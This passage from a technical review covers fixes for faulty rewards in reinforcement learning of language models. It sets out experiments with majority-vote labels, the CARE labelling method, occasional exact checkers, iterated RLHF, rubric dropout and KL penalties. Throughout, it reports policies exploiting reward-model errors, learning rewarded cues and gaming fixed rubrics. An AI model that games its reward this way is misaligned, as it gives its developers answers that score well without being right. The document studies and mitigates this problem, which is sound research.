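An average J doesn't solve this problem. If J is 0.9 on 90% of prompts and 0 on the rest, its average is 0.81. Dividing by 0.81 makes every update 23% larger, including the random ones from the region at chance, where it would make more sense to reduce the weight of the scores. The correction also doesn't suit fixed errors, because their rates change during training.

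### Dropping prompts and buying labels

Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, tested how much it helps to leave out prompts with bad rewards. They trained Qwen3 models on maths problems with majority-vote labels, and accuracy rose at first but soon collapsed. When they used the answer key to remove the problems whose majority answer was wrong, training remained stable. This is strong evidence that the wrong votes caused the collapse, but a developer without an answer key has to guess which votes are wrong.

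They then asked which problems are most worth paying to label. They measure this by the distance between two lists of advantages for the same group of answers, one computed from the true label and the other from the vote. Suppose three of eight answers agree on a wrong result, two are right, and the other three each give a different wrong result. The distance is 4.8, and the cosine between the two lists is −0.45, so the vote pushes the policy partly away from the right answer. If none of the eight is right, the distance is 2.8. A true label would then remove a misleading push, but it would have no right answer to reinforce.

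Computing the distance requires the true label, so their method, CARE, trains two small classifiers to predict which labels would be useful. The classifiers use the policy's internal activations, the lengths of its answers and how often the answers agree. For each batch, CARE does three things:

- It keeps the problems with the most reliable votes and reduces their weight according to its remaining doubt.
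- It buys true labels for the 20% of problems where they should help most.
- It drops the rest.

The table shows average accuracy on six maths benchmarks.

| Labels used in training | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 14.9% | 14.7% | 25.4% |
| Votes for every problem | 23.2% | 32.0% | 36.5% |
| True labels for a random 20%, votes for the rest | 22.9% | 32.2% | 35.5% |
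| True labels for the most valuable 20%, votes for the rest | 22.8% | 35.0% | 39.5% |
| CARE | 25.7% | 37.1% | 43.6% |
| True labels for every problem | 26.7% | 41.1% | 44.6% |

Labelling randomly chosen problems made almost no difference, because many wrong votes remained. CARE even did better than a method that chose exactly the most valuable labels but kept the votes for the other 80% of problems. Dropping the unlabelled problems also improved the other selection methods. Much of CARE's advantage therefore seems to come from ignoring doubtful rewards.

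This approach addresses fixed errors on particular prompts, and it works best if someone can supply a reliable answer. If no one can, dropping those prompts still stops direct training on guesses, but it doesn't stop the effects of training on other prompts.

### Alternating with a trusted checker

A developer may have a reliable checker that is too expensive to use at every step. To test whether occasional use is enough, Egashira and colleagues alternated an exact checker with the faulty ones from their arithmetic experiments.

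For errors that had caused a plateau, using the exact checker once every 10 steps mostly turned the plateau into a delay. For an error that had caused a collapse, the same schedule only slowed the collapse, but using the exact checker every second step prevented it.

In most cases the policy kept the rewarded cue but learned to combine it with correct reasoning. The faulty checker then accepted everything, so its scores were tied and had no effect. All the useful training happened on the steps that used the exact checker.

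Average rewards help explain why collapse is harder to prevent. If answers with the cue are always wrong, they earn a reward 90% of the time when the exact checker runs every tenth step, but only half the time when it runs every second step. The second case resembles the earlier run in which the checker accepted wrong answers containing "python" half the time, which did little harm. The comparison is rough because GRPO normalizes rewards separately at each step.

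Checking every second step only halves the number of checks. If the developer knows where the reward model is weak, using the trusted checker for every prompt in that region and nowhere else may require fewer checks, though Egashira and colleagues did not test this.

### Retraining the reward model

If a reward model is guessing because the policy's answers no longer resemble the preference data, the direct remedy is to collect preferences on the new answers, retrain the reward model, and train the policy again.

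Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, repeated this cycle four times with a 410-million-parameter policy. They used a 7-billion-parameter reward model in place of human labellers. Each round added comparisons for 1,000 prompts, and they trained much smaller reward models on these comparisons.

The reward models became more robust with each round, and true reward rose. Training on all the comparisons collected so far, not just the latest ones, worked best. But most methods gained little after the third round, and some over-optimization remained after the fourth with every method the researchers tried.

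The starting point for each round of policy training also mattered. Restarting from the original policy was reliable but limited how far the policy could improve. Policies that carried over earlier training often failed to recover from early over-optimization, so correcting the reward model doesn't necessarily undo what a policy learned from the reward model's earlier errors.

New comparisons help only if the labeller can tell which answer is better. In this experiment the labeller was right by definition. In Wen and colleagues' reading task, people judging the trained policy's answers were wrong more often than right, so a new reward model trained on their labels would have learned the same mistakes.

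### Rubric dropout

When a rubric stays the same, a policy can learn a shortcut that satisfies one requirement and collect the reward at every step. Yang and colleagues make this harder by leaving out a random part of each rubric, chosen again at every step. They score all answers in a group against the same reduced rubric, so the scores remain comparable. The method needs no extra labels or calls to the judge.

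They trained Qwen3 models on medical and science rubrics, with one run per setting. The table gives the stronger judge's score on separate test prompts, averaged over steps 400 to 600.

| Model and subject | Full rubric | About 30% dropped | About 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, medical | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| 8B, science | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4B, medical | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| 4B, science | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
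| 1.7B, medical | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| 1.7B, science | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Dropping 60% of the medical requirements left the 8B model's score half a point lower than with the full rubric, probably because too little of the rubric remained. POW3R, a method that gives more weight to the requirements that best separate the answers, also did worse than the full rubric (27.0 against 28.2). Yang and colleagues suggest that this weighting concentrates training on the requirements the policy is learning to exploit.

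Near-duplicate requirements weaken the method. If three requirements reward the same habit and each has a 50% chance of being left out, all three are left out together only 12.5% of the time. Dropping similar requirements as a block raises this to 50%. This change improved the stronger judge's scores in both subjects and at all three model sizes.

Dropout slows the exploitation of a rubric but doesn't stop it. The 8B science policy fell 16.4 points from its peak with half the rubric dropped and 21.5 points with the full rubric. The best medical scores were almost the same (31.5 and 31.2), so a developer could get much of the benefit without dropout by using the stronger judge to choose when to stop.

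It is also unclear why the method works. Before normalization, dropout leaves the average direction of the updates unchanged and adds noise, mostly for answers that depend on a single requirement. Yang and colleagues offer this only as an intuition. If the judge overrates long answers on every requirement, those answers still get a bonus whichever requirements are dropped.

### The KL penalty as a default

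Unlike most of these methods, the KL penalty doesn't require knowing where the reward model is guessing. It limits both random drift and how far the policy moves toward a cue. In experiments by Banerjee and colleagues, ordinary PPO made the 7-billion-parameter policy worse 28% of the time under the tightest KL limit and 64% of the time under the loosest.

But the KL penalty limits good changes as well as bad ones. The exponential formula for the KL-penalized optimum shows this trade-off when applied to raw scores. Suppose 20% of answers are right at first, and 20% of answers in a region at chance contain a cue worth 0.5 points.

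| β | Right answers, perfect checker | Right answers, checker with J of 0.3 | Answers with the cue, region at chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 25% | 29% |
| 0.3 | 88% | 40% | 57% |
| 0.1 | nearly 100% | 83% | 97% |

With β at 1, the cue spreads little, but even a perfect checker can raise the share of right answers only to 40%. With β at 0.1, both the cue and right answers spread almost completely. The middle column also shows why random errors can lower final accuracy under a KL penalty, as Gupta and Joshi report, while without the penalty they might only slow learning.

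A single β is therefore a reasonable precaution when nobody knows where the errors are, but it applies the same penalty everywhere. A developer who knew even roughly where the reward model is weak could use a strong penalty there and a weak one elsewhere. RAPO has a similar effect. If every answer to a prompt has the same variance, dividing the scores by that variance is equivalent to multiplying β by it. With GRPO, the division would have to come after group normalization, which would otherwise cancel it.
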